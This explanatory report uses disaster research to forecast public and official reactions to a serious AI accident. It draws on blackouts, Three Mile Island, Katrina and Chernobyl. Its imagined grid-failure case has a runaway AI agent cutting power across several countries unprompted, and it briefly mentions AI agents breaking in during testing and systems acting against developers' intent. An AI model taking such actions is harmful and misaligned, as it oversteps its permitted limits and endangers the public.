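# How societies would likely respond to a serious AI accident, judging by disaster research

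## What would count as a serious AI accident, and what can disaster research say about it?

Disaster research is the branch of social science that studies how people, organisations and governments behave when something disrupts ordinary life on a large scale. Most of its evidence comes from floods, tornadoes, earthquakes, explosions and chemical spills. A serious AI accident would be a new kind of event for the field, but some of the reactions to it would be familiar. Researchers have often studied whether neighbours help one another, whether officials release or withhold information, how people look for someone to blame, and whether legislators change the law. How far their findings apply depends on the kind of accident, and "AI accident" covers events with very little in common.

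### Accidents, near misses and warning shots

In the broad sense, an AI accident is an event in which an AI system contributes materially to serious harm through malfunction, an action nobody intended, or misuse. Some writers define it more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, uses the word only for unintentional failures, and treats deliberate misuse and AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent as separate problems. These distinctions help engineers, since each problem needs a different fix, but they are less useful for forecasting public reactions, because people will react before they know the cause. For days after a blackout, nobody may know whether it came from a bug, an attack or a system pursuing its own goal, and intent will affect reactions only once people learn of it.

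The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common standards, stays close to the broad sense. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as any event or series of events in which the development, use (including intentional misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. An incident is serious if, for example, somebody dies. It is an "AI disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

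California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, sets a different bar of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents. A breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below both thresholds. Depending on the definition, then, a "serious" accident can begin at one death or at 51 deaths or serious injuries, and only accidents well above the lower figure would test a whole society's response.

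The size of an event also changes the character of the response. Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer (2021), in *Sociology of Disasters*, distinguish emergencies, disasters and catastrophes. The fire brigade and police handle an emergency, such as a house fire, with little help from the public. A disaster upsets a community's routine and draws in volunteers and outside agencies. A catastrophe can strike several states or nations at once and leave each with little help to spare for the others. Quarantelli (1994), one of the field's founders, argued in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* that a disaster differs from an everyday accident in kind. He cited a massive fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, where a research team identified 346 organisations on the site. No standard procedure covers dealings among that many organisations unfamiliar with one another. Disaster researchers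 therefore use "accident" for a small event, whereas an "AI accident" can be of any size.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. The break-ins by AI agents during testing in 2026 are borderline cases. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and to officials. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes the usual idea of a warning shot as a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment". Whether an event qualifies depends on what people conclude from it, which the damage alone does not determine. A near miss qualifies if it frightens a parliament, while an accident that kills hundreds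 may not if everyone blames a careless contractor.

### How disaster researchers gather evidence

After a munitions ship blew up in Halifax harbour, Nova Scotia, in 1917, Samuel Henry Prince wrote the first English-language social science dissertation on disaster. Systematic work began during the Cold War. Around 1950, according to Peek and colleagues, the US military began paying university teams to study tornadoes, fires, plane crashes and chemical releases to learn how American civilians would hold up under extreme stress. In 1963 Quarantelli and two colleagues founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. The center established the field's characteristic method, the quick-response study, in which researchers travel to the scene soon after the event and interview survivors, responders and officials. Quarantelli (1997), in *The Disaster Research Center (DRC) Field Studies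 of Organized Behavior*, counts more than 450 field studies up to 1989, and the center's obituary of its founder, *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*, gives a later total of about 700. Researchers also survey the affected population and use records of crime or clinic visits, then compare cases to find recurring patterns.

Disaster research is biased toward certain places and kinds of events, as Quarantelli acknowledged in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988). Most of the field studies took place in America, dealt with sudden disasters, and concentrated on the emergency itself and preparation for it. Famines and epidemics, which are more common in poorer countries, got much less attention. The technological cases are typically explosions, chemical spills and transport crashes, which are very different from accidents involving software that acts on its own. Early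 researchers also wanted to refute tales of panic and looting, so they emphasized altruism. Peek and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Kathleen Tierney, call this the "good news" frame, and they list what it hid, from violence against women to backlash against minorities. By the time of Tierney's review, *From the Margins to the Mainstream?* (2007), researchers were more willing to admit that solidarity and conflict occur in the same disaster.

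Hindsight also weakens disaster research. Field teams set out only after an event has been recognized as a disaster, so the record holds few events that began the same way but did little harm. Survivors reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and analysts already know how the event ended. These problems do limited damage to findings about whether people trampled one another at the exits, for example. They are much more serious when explaining why one accident led to a treaty and another did not, because the whole argument then rests on a handful of famous cases.

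### Natural and technological disasters, and the three stages of a response

A technological disaster is one that people trace to human-made systems, such as a reactor accident or an oil spill, while a natural disaster starts with a storm or an earthquake. The distinction is blurry. Peek and colleagues reject the phrase "natural disaster" because the harm a storm does depends on the buildings it hits and on who can afford to live out of its way. The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble* describes a case that fits both categories. In 1972 a mountaintop dam full of coal waste gave way in West Virginia, destroying about 550 homes and killing more than 100 people. The families downstream experienced this industrial failure as a flood. Issues in Science and Technology's *Risky business*, a review of Charles Perrow's book *The Next Catastrophe*, adds deliberate disasters as a third class.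 AI accidents could be industrial or deliberate, and some would be hard to classify.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the distinction affects how people behave. Baum (1983) compared research on both kinds of disaster and concluded that technological catastrophes are more likely to have long-term effects, to reach people beyond the point of impact and to pose different types of threat. Quarantelli (1988, 1994) concluded nearly the opposite, that research had found no significant behavioural difference. Both can be right, because they concern different periods. Quarantelli was writing mainly about preparing for an emergency and getting through it, when a person with a blocked road and an injured neighbour faces much the same problem whatever blocked the road. Baum was writing about lasting effects. Peek and colleagues report that chronic crises with clear human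 culpability are more likely to leave a "corrosive community", where distrust and conflict persist.

It helps, then, to keep three stages of a response apart.

The first stage is behaviour in the opening days: who flees, who helps, and what officials announce. There is a lot of evidence about this stage, and much of it should apply to a new kind of hazard. The second stage is the dispute over blame in the following months, when investigators, lawyers, companies and politicians give rival accounts of what went wrong. Oil spills are a better guide to this stage than floods. The third stage is the change of rules, which usually takes years. Most field teams have gone home by then, and the evidence comes from political scientists and historians who compare a small number of cases.

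Forecasts about one stage of an AI accident need evidence about that stage, but they often rely on evidence about another. Disasters do broadly bring people together in the first week, but this doesn't show that an AI disaster would bring governments together in the third stage. The two stages involve different people with different interests, so a woman sharing her generator with her street is not evidence about whether her government will sign an agreement on AI three years later.

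### Three imagined cases

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, sorts possible AI crises by origin into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, which arises from society's growing dependence on AI. Three imagined cases loosely correspond to these categories.

In the grid failure, a runaway AI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, with access to other computers) cuts electric power in several countries without being told to. The power is out for a week before engineers contain the agent.

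In the epidemic scenario, a small group starts a disease outbreak with help from an AI system. The AI works as its makers intended, except that its safeguards fail to stop the group.

In the gradual-harm scenario, AI-assisted attacks and AI failures accumulate over several years. Fraud increases, hospitals lose access to their records for a few days at a time, and automated systems make batches of wrong decisions. The total harm grows large, but no single day stands out.

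Five features decide how well old evidence fits each case.

| Feature | Grid failure | Epidemic | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible? | At once, to everybody | After a delay, as illness; the AI's part stays hidden | Mostly in statistics |
| Can anyone show the cause? | Probably, if the agent's logs survive | Only in two steps: a deliberate release, then the AI's contribution | Sometimes for one event, hardly for the total |
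| Is it confined in place and time? | Largely: several countries, one week | No | No |
| Is there a culprit? | Companies, none of which meant it | Yes, and people who did mean it | Very many small ones |
| Do people depend on what failed? | Totally on the grid, partly on AI | Little on the AI for coping with the disease, much for other things | Increasingly |

The grid failure is the closest to what field teams have studied. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists critical infrastructure failure as an example of a sudden-onset disaster, alongside earthquakes and chemical explosions. Researchers could study the first days much as they would any long blackout. But residents could not see that the danger was over, as they can when a flood recedes. Copies of the runaway agent's underlying model might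 be running in thousands of other places, and no resident could check whether they were safe. Switching the model off everywhere, the obvious remedy, might also do damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that simultaneous failure across the main AI providers could bring down dependent systems from banking to food distribution, and a precautionary shutdown would affect a bank that relied on them in much the same way.

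The older evidence fits the epidemic less well. UNDRR counts epidemic disease as slow-onset, and the American field teams seldom covered events of that kind. An epidemic also differs from a flood because visiting a sick neighbour can spread the harm. Another difference is that an enemy caused it. Peek and colleagues cite a review of studies covering 60,000 disaster survivors, which found worse psychological harm after mass violence such as terrorism than after natural or technological disasters, although the severity of people's exposure mattered at least as much. The AI system's role might never be publicly established. Investigators would first have to prove that someone released the pathogen, and then that the group could not have done so as easily, or at all, without the system's help. Much of the evidence for the second step would be on a company's servers. This difficulty is common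 to all three cases, since private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI failures.

Disaster research has least to offer on gradual harms, because they have no opening days to study. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions", meaning that they are ongoing, individually minor, and spread over a large population, with no clear start or end. One of their examples is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reporting laws that cover only single incidents miss these harms. SB 53 doesn't provide for adding small incidents together, and the EU's AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but sets out no way of detecting the pattern. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and issue an alert when the losses leave an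 agreed range.

That baseline barely exists for AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on news reports, so a rise in its count may mean more harm or more news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a rise may also reflect only wider use of AI. Analysts can work out a collision rate per mile for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions and mileage, but they can't work out a comparable rate for most other uses of AI. The paper therefore proposes that expert panels declare what phase a type of harm has reached, as health agencies do with diseases. One of its phases, "endemic and unmitigated", describes the gradual case, in which harm stays at a high, steady level and has become a routine feature of the system. People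 get used to endemic harms, which may be the most important difference between this case and the other two.

### Telling coordination from fragmentation

Coordination means that actors adopt shared rules, exchange information or jointly restrain themselves, within a country or between countries. Fragmentation means that they respond separately or against one another, through rival accounts of the accident, conflicting rules, secrecy or faster competition. Both terms are easy to apply too loosely after an accident, so it helps to specify beforehand what an observer would look for.

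Only actions count as coordination or fragmentation, so a declaration of concern is neither. After the grid failure, it would be coordination if the developer gave the agent's logs to investigators from every country that lost power, and competing developers then tested their own systems for the same fault and published what they found. It would be fragmentation if governments classified the logs and each named a different company as the cause. A company that halts a product on its own shows restraint, but the halt counts as coordination only if others agree to do the same or if it is conditional on others halting too.

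Countries can share rules without passing identical laws. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, and leaves each country to decide how to respond. Governments that required reports on those seven criteria after an accident would be coordinating, even if their penalties were very different. They would be fragmenting if they wrote incompatible definitions and barred companies from sending incident data abroad, even if their public statements were similar.

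An accident can increase cooperation among some actors while reducing it among others. A group of allies might pool everything they know about the accident and, in the same month, cut a rival off from chips and data. Cooperation can also change over time. Companies may share data in the first week, stop when the lawsuits arrive, and start again five years later because a new law requires it. Anyone judging the outcome therefore has to specify which actors and what date they mean, and compare what those actors are doing then with what they were doing before the accident.

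## Would people panic or help one another?

Most people caught in a disaster do not panic, and many help others. Disaster researchers have reported this since the early 1950s. Their evidence comes mainly from visible events that ended quickly, so it needs some testing before anyone applies it to a power cut caused by software or to an engineered disease.

Disaster researchers use "panic" more narrowly than most people do. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, reserves the word for irrational or groundless flight with complete disregard for others, which excludes screaming or running from a collapsing tower. To show how loosely people apply the word, he cites a fire official who described "absolute unrestrained panic" after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. The official was complaining that he couldn't keep out hundreds of people who wanted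 to go in and search for survivors.

### What the field studies found

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation in Chicago, ran the first large programme of disaster fieldwork from 1950 to 1954, under an army contract. After a tornado wrecked Judsonia, Arkansas, in 1952, a NORC team spent two weeks interviewing 423 people in and around the town, for an average of an hour and a half each. They asked whether people had heeded warning signs, panicked, wept, prayed or had nightmares afterwards. When Charles Fritz and Eli Marks summarised the NORC studies in 1954, they reported that few people had lost control. Poor coordination was the bigger problem, because people acted on their own ideas of what had happened and what needed doing.

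In a 1954 article, Quarantelli, who had trained on the NORC teams, concluded that people panic when they think they may be trapped, feel powerless against the threat, and feel that nobody will help them. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli 2001) explains that panic requires some hope of escape, so people in sunken submarines or collapsed mines don't panic, because they see no way out. Auf der Heide adds that the exits must seem to be closing fast and that flight must look like the only way to survive. These conditions seldom occur together, and they are much more likely to in a burning nightclub than in a city without electricity.

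Panic may be rare even in a burning nightclub. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, killed 165 people, and British newspapers blamed panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes what the sociologist Norris Johnson found when he investigated. People queued calmly at the two side exits until smoke and fire entered the room. Then some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but they didn't attack the people in front of them. The room held about three times as many people as its exits could handle, and comedians on the stage continued their act after staff announced the fire. More urgency would probably have saved lives. Auf der Heide cites a study by P. G. Wood of more than 2,000 people in 952 building fires. About 5% of them did something that increased their own risk, and Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour.

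Clarke's account of the 2001 World Trade Center evacuation relies on individual stories, such as that of a man who judged 95% of the people around him completely calm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later gathered better evidence, interviewing about 800 survivors by telephone and more than 200 in person. It estimated that about 99% of the people below the floors the aircraft hit got out. Clarke attributes much of the evacuation's success to the evacuees' self-control. But the towers were less than half full that morning, and packed stairwells would have tested that self-control more.

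Fritz went further. In *Disasters and Mental Health* (written in 1961, published in 1996), he asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions". He drew on 18 years of experience and fieldwork that began during the Second World War. He argued that in ordinary life people suffer privately, each with a different trouble, while a disaster makes suffering public, weakens differences of rank, and gives everybody something urgent and useful to do. The result is a "community of sufferers", which can include even people who were isolated before. Other researchers call this a therapeutic community. Many field studies have found the solidarity he described, but the evidence for his claim about mental health is weaker. That claim rests more on his reading of many field reports than on controlled comparisons, and later surveys have found lasting psychological harm among survivors.

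The London bombings of 7 July 2005 came closer to Quarantelli's conditions. Suicide bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus, and train passengers sat in dark, smoky tunnels, many of them expecting to die. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, and found that helping was common and selfish behaviour was rare. Many of the accounts came from the press, which tends to favour stories of heroism, and survivors may not mention that they pushed someone. Still, the passengers were mostly strangers, so the accounts give evidence of how strangers behave in such a place, which most of the older studies could not.

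Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, calls panic "quite rare at least in the United States", but concedes that nobody has the statistics because nobody has surveyed a full set of disasters. Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances". Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, still finds panic flight rare in the research on evacuations, but asks for more rigorous comparisons.

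The definition of panic is also a problem. If panic must be irrational and selfish, then almost any flight stops being panic once a researcher learns the reason for it, and the rarity of panic is weak evidence about whether frightened people do damage. The evidence on helping doesn't have this problem. After a tornado hit Wichita Falls, Texas, in 1979, 59% of the uninjured victims researchers interviewed had helped somebody within minutes. Only 13% of the people rescued said their rescuer came from an emergency organisation.

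### Why people help

The simplest explanation is that people keep their everyday roles and ties in a disaster. At the Supper Club, staff with no fire training helped 76% of the surveyed survivors get out, much as they had been looking after the same guests an hour before. In a 1965 flood in Denver, 92% of the families who evacuated left together. Anthony Mawson's *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) argues that people in danger typically move toward familiar people and places, and that separation from them is more stressful than physical danger. This attachment can also put people at risk of death if they delay their escape or go back inside for a relative.

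Old roles don't cover everything, because hardly anyone has a routine for a tunnel full of smoke. The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian proposed that people form new norms on the spot. They ask one another what is going on, somebody suggests an explanation and something to do, and others go along. Soon the group has a rule, such as letting the injured out first. This fits how people treat warnings. According to Auf der Heide, they usually react with disbelief at first, and if the warning seems credible they check it with the radio, friends or neighbours. But a group can also settle on a bad rule, such as accepting theft from shops for the night.

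Drury and his colleagues add an explanation of why strangers help one another. When a bomb goes off on a train, each passenger realises that everyone in the carriage faces the same danger. People who had been ignoring one another start to think of themselves as "us", so one passenger's injury becomes everybody's concern. They also come to expect help from the others, which makes it worth starting something no one could finish alone, like forcing a door.

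Some evidence supports these steps. For *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), the same three psychologists interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, and those who had identified strongly with the crowd described more solidarity. Drury, Brown, González and Miranda (2016) surveyed 1,240 adults affected by the 2010 earthquake in Chile. Survivors who had felt a common fate identified more with one another, and those who identified more also tended to give more emotional support. Both studies relied on memory, though, and people who helped may remember a sense of unity *because* they helped.

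The explanations lead to different forecasts for an AI accident. If family members are scattered across a city and can't phone each other, family ties will pull them away from the strangers beside them. Shared identity has a different weakness because it depends on people knowing that others are in the same danger.

### Looting, hoarding and flight

On the evening of 13 July 1977, New York lost its electricity for about a day. People looted or damaged some 1,600 shops and set more than 1,000 fires, and the police made more than 3,700 arrests. The city's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 brought little looting, so darkness can't be the whole explanation. In 1977 New York was in a heatwave, unemployment was high, and the city had laid off police officers to avoid bankruptcy. The 1965 blackout began late on a November afternoon, while many shopkeepers were still in their shops. Robert Curvin and Bruce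 Porter found in *Blackout Looting!* (1979) that experienced criminals looted first and more ordinary residents joined after watching others carry goods away, which looks like a harmful new norm forming.

After the Chilean earthquake, people in the city of Concepción emptied supermarkets, taking food and water but also televisions. The government sent thousands of soldiers and imposed a curfew. In some neighbourhoods, residents built barricades and stood guard together because of rumours that looters were coming for their homes. Drury and his colleagues found much mutual support in the same disaster. Both can be true, because people on one street may become very united against the next street. The two cases disprove the strong claim that theft stops during disasters, but they are weak evidence for panic, because looters who wait for others to go first, or who choose the electrical shop, are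 calculating.

Hoarding is a harder case because decent people do it. On 7 May 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its pipeline for five days. The line carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers queued to fill their tanks, and more than ten thousand filling stations ran out of fuel, including some in parts of Florida that the pipeline does not supply.

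This can happen without anyone panicking. Suppose that a station's regular customers each use a tank of petrol every ten days, so the station normally sells a tenth of their combined tank capacity per day. If their tanks are half full on average and they all top up on the same day, they will want half of that capacity, which is five days' worth of sales. Joining the queue early is sensible for any driver who believes that other drivers will fill up, even one who doesn't believe that fuel is short. Aguirre mentions bank runs as an example of flight set off by mass hysteria, but a run on petrol can start without hysteria. It does require people to act separately, with no assurance that the others will hold back.

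The flight from Three Mile Island was the largest apparent overreaction of the four. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at this nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles, a few thousand people, to leave. About 144,000 left, roughly four in ten of the people living within 15 miles, according to Cynthia Flynn's telephone survey for the federal nuclear regulator. Later estimates put the radiation doses outside the plant very low, so in hindsight hardly anyone needed to leave.

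The evacuees do not seem to have panicked. Most of those in Flynn's survey said that the situation had seemed dangerous and the information confusing. They typically drove about 100 miles, and most stayed with relatives or friends. The governor's advice had also unintentionally given other people reason to worry. If the air was unsafe for a pregnant woman, her husband and her ten-year-old had reason to doubt that it was safe for them. Clarke notes that the utility had withheld how serious the situation was for fear of causing panic.

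Auf der Heide reports that when a flood warning is vague, people use the vagueness to play down the danger. But when the threat is unfamiliar or invisible, such as chemicals or radiation, they sometimes assume the worst and leave without waiting for an order.

Whether people panicked should be judged by what they knew at the time and how they treated others. By that test, the families who left Harrisburg were protecting themselves reasonably, given poor information. The drivers in the petrol queues mostly were too, but by filling up as a precaution they took fuel from people who needed it more. Behaviour like the drivers' may be the greater worry for anyone planning for an AI accident, because calming people down would not necessarily stop it.

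### The grid failure and the epidemic

In the grid failure, the first evening would resemble earlier blackouts. Decades of evidence indicate that people would free others from lifts, direct traffic and check on elderly neighbours. A run on petrol, cash and bottled water within a day or so is almost as predictable. Looting would probably depend on the place, as it did in New York.

How people would behave in the later days is less certain, because a week is much longer than any of the New York blackouts. The best comparison may be Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria left many homes without power for months in 2017. Columbia Gorge News reports that research there found survivors helping one another despite political, economic and religious divides and past conflicts. This is encouraging, but Puerto Ricans could see that the danger had passed, unlike people waiting out a runaway AI agent.

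Communications would also fail, at least in part. Telephone circuits have repeatedly jammed during disasters for about fifty years, and Auf der Heide cites one study in which this happened with as few as 10% of telephones in use at once. On 11 September 2001, call volume in the New York area doubled. People who can't reach their relatives by phone go looking for them in person if they live within driving distance. After a grid failure, they would be driving with little fuel and no working traffic lights. Neighbours can still help one another without phones. Researchers interviewed 43 survivors who had been buried by gas explosions in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 1992, and relatives and neighbours had dug out all of them within two hours. But moving supplies such as insulin between districts requires communications. Mutual aid would therefore probably be strong within walking distance and much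 weaker beyond it, though the claim about more distant aid is an inference.

False messages are an old problem in disasters. On the night of 20 August 1955, for example, days after a flood in Port Jervis, New York, a rumour spread that a dam had broken, and a fire truck repeated it over a loudspeaker. *Analysis of the Respondent Data*, a chapter of a study of the episode, covers 107 randomly chosen residents. Of the 78 who heard the false report, 26 fled and 17 more were getting ready to leave when they heard it was untrue. None of the 26 fled alone, and nearly 90% lived in the part of town that had just flooded. Before leaving or deciding to stay, 33 of the 78 tried to check the report. Some tried the local radio station, but it was off the air.

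The rumour was harder to undo than to start. About 62% of those who heard the report believed it the first time, while 45% believed the denial after hearing it from one source, even though officials delivered about four-fifths of the denials and only a fifth of the warnings. Half of those who had fled stayed away until they had heard at least three denials. Radio announcers avoided the word "dam" in case listeners caught only part of the sentence.

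A Swedish radio station got a very different result when it broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. In the survey that Quarantelli describes, fewer than 10% of the audience believed the programme at all, fewer than 1% reacted in any way, and nobody fled, although other media reported widespread panic within an hour. The people of Port Jervis, by contrast, had just been through a flood and had worried about that dam for years. Most of them heard the warning from relatives, friends or strangers, but some also heard sirens, which many residents took for the official signal of a disaster. These differences suggest that a fabricated message would do most damage during a real emergency, when it fits what people already fear and seems to have official backing. AI systems can imitate a mayor's voice cheaply, and a blackout would cut people off from many of the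 sources they use to check what they hear. We can only guess how many people such a message would move. The two cases give little reason to expect people to trample one another, but quite a lot of reason to expect needless evacuations and a loss of trust in true warnings.

The epidemic would be a harder test of mutual aid, because contact spreads the disease. People who sought out their families, as Mawson describes, would carry it with them. The record from the influenza pandemic of 1918 is mixed. Auf der Heide describes nurses volunteering before the Red Cross had money to pay them, neighbours bringing food to tenements, and taxi drivers who never refused to take the sick to hospital. John Barry's history *The Great Influenza* gives darker accounts, including a Red Cross report that people in rural Kentucky were starving because healthy neighbours would not go near them. Both helping and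 avoiding the sick were probably common, but nobody measured the proportions.

COVID-19 showed that people can help at a distance when communications work. In March 2020, about 750,000 people in England signed up within days to deliver medicines, drive patients and telephone isolated people for the health service. The opinion essay *Scrap the Myth of Panic* (Greer, 2021) points out that the frightened residents of Wuhan, Milan and New York did not riot or loot. It also cites the historian Samuel Cohn, whose survey of epidemics since antiquity found that most strengthened the social order.

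Cohn also found exceptions, and one closely resembles the epidemic scenario. During the cholera outbreaks of the 1830s, crowds in several European countries attacked doctors and officials whom they wrongly suspected of poisoning the poor. In the epidemic scenario somebody really would have released the disease, and until investigators found the culprits, some people would probably turn on whomever they already distrusted. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 is only partly reassuring. Passengers walked out without pushing, and one woman who realised she had inhaled nerve gas helped two others find treatment, but the danger ended within hours and the victims could see one another coughing.

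People may help one another least in the gradual-harm scenario. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-run fraud loses them alone, at a different time from other victims, and often feels embarrassed. Fritz thought that disasters heal because they turn private suffering into public suffering, but here it would stay private. Victims can sometimes overcome this isolation themselves. After the London bombings, survivors from one of the trains found each other online and formed a group, Kings Cross United. But those survivors had the train in common, and no comparable study shows whether people harmed by the same AI system in different towns and different years would come to see themselves as a group.

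## How would those in charge behave?

The public seldom panics in a disaster, but officials who expect panic may withhold useful warnings or send police to guard shops while survivors are still waiting for rescue. In the first days of an AI accident, such mistakes could do more harm than frightened residents would.

### Elite panic

People who complain of panic in a disaster nearly always mean panic among the public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) looked instead at officials and other powerful people. They used "elite panic" to cover three possibilities: elites may fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, or they may panic themselves. Clarke and Chess illustrated these with examples and called their argument "evocative, not definitive". The paper gives researchers something to look for, but doesn't estimate how common elite panic is.

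The fear of panic is the best documented of the three, because officials have often admitted to it. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) quotes a nurse in Wuhan who wrote in January 2020 that hospital managers still wouldn't allow protective clothing, "because it might stir up panic". President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he did not want to create panic about COVID-19, and health officials in California argued against masks because they might add to the alarm. The habit is much older than the pandemic. In August 1918 New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, said there was not "the slightest danger" of an influenza epidemic in the city. On 1 October he announced the disease was in check. Five days later the city recorded 2,070 new cases in 24 hours, and he waited another week before admitting to an emergency. His reassurances were wrong, though New York still had a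 lower death rate than Boston or Philadelphia.

The risk communication consultants Sandman and Lanard (2003) trace this "fear of fear" to two worries. Officials rightly expect criticism if they frighten people. They also expect people to find the fear unbearable and permanent, which is usually wrong.

Elites can cause panic directly. Clarke mentions a 2001 football match in Ghana where police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and 130 people died in what the public took for a stampede. More often, officials cause alarm unintentionally, as the governor did at Three Mile Island.

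The claim that elites themselves panic is the hardest to prove, because outsiders see only their decisions. In October 2001, after a letter containing anthrax spores reached the US Senate, the leaders of the House of Representatives sent its members home for several days while the Senate kept working. The *New York Post* called them wimps, but closing the building may have been sensible, since nobody knew how far the spores had spread.

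Clarke and Chess drew some of their evidence from their own research on those anthrax attacks, in which 22 people fell ill and five died, according to Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*. The project summary, *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*, comes from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. The team compared four places in New Jersey: one with several cases, one with a suspected case, one with two false reports and one with no anthrax at all. They interviewed more than 50 doctors, police officers, health officials and other decision makers. They found a lot of confusion about who had responsibility and authority, but also that local police and health agencies often worked well together, especially where people had got to know one another before the attacks. The summary concludes that elite panic "needs further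 conceptualizing and research", so this fieldwork is better evidence of confusion over authority than of officials panicking.

The public, meanwhile, mostly asked questions. *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* (Mott, Treadwell and colleagues, 2002) analysed 11,063 calls made over five weeks to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Nearly six in ten callers asked about vaccines. Some experts still called this panic, but believing that the public is panicking does not always lead to secrecy. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, quoted Tara O'Toole of Johns Hopkins University as saying that the public was panicking and that officials should therefore release *more* information.

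### False reports after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, and most of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) examines two weeks of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. At first Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, put search and rescue ahead of everything else. Then the papers reported large armed groups roaming the city, and the police superintendent said armed thugs held the convention center, where thousands of people had taken shelter. Other reports described murders and the rape of children in the Superdome, the stadium that served as the main shelter.

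Within three days of Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and the mayor of New Orleans had ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead of looking for survivors. Blanco announced that National Guard troops with experience in Iraq had arrived with their rifles "locked and loaded". About a thousand military police stormed the convention center, searched hundreds of evacuees for guns, drugs and alcohol, and sent them back inside to wait for buses. By 13 September the military had deployed more than 72,000 troops, the most for any natural disaster in US history.

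Journalists later found the worst stories groundless. A month after the storm, nobody had corroborated any report of rape at either shelter. By then the false stories had done damage. Tierney and her colleagues argue that taking police off rescue work reduced stranded people's chances of survival, and that the curfew probably stopped neighbours from helping one another. Nobody has worked out how many people died because police were reassigned. On 4 September, police officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

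The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They chose articles they considered typical and did not count how many took each view. They also had no solid data on how much looting there was, and some certainly took place. It is also hard to say that the press misled officials, because the governor, the police superintendent and the city's homeland security chief were themselves sources for the stories. The press and officials probably repeated rumours to each other, each treating the other's statements as confirmation.

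Officials also can't assume that every report of disorder is false. Tierney and colleagues describe large-scale looting on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli investigated the looting and attributed it to the near-total destruction of the island, the collapse of its government, the lack of any news about when help would come, and resentments from before the storm. So a government may cause the disorder it fears if it stops functioning and tells people nothing.

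### Chernobyl, and what silence does to trust

The Soviet government kept quiet about a far more dangerous event. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, spent that Saturday much as usual, with children playing outside. Buses evacuated them only the next afternoon. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination on their shoes. Moscow at first denied any accident, then acknowledged one in a few sentences on the evening news. Kyiv still held its May Day parade, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

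After the Chernobyl accident, officials could have told families at once to stop giving their children fresh milk, which contained radioactive iodine. A United Nations scientific committee later counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, many of them due to that milk.

Silence also destroyed trust. Other countries could detect the radiation, and once foreign broadcasts reported the accident, Soviet citizens knew that their government had left them in danger. In early May, families crowded Kyiv's railway station to send their children away. For years afterwards, people in contaminated districts doubted official assurances, including true ones. The loss of trust is hard to measure because Soviet citizens already had good reasons to distrust their government before 1986. The government kept silent partly because it feared panic, but also because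 it wanted to protect the reputation of its reactors.

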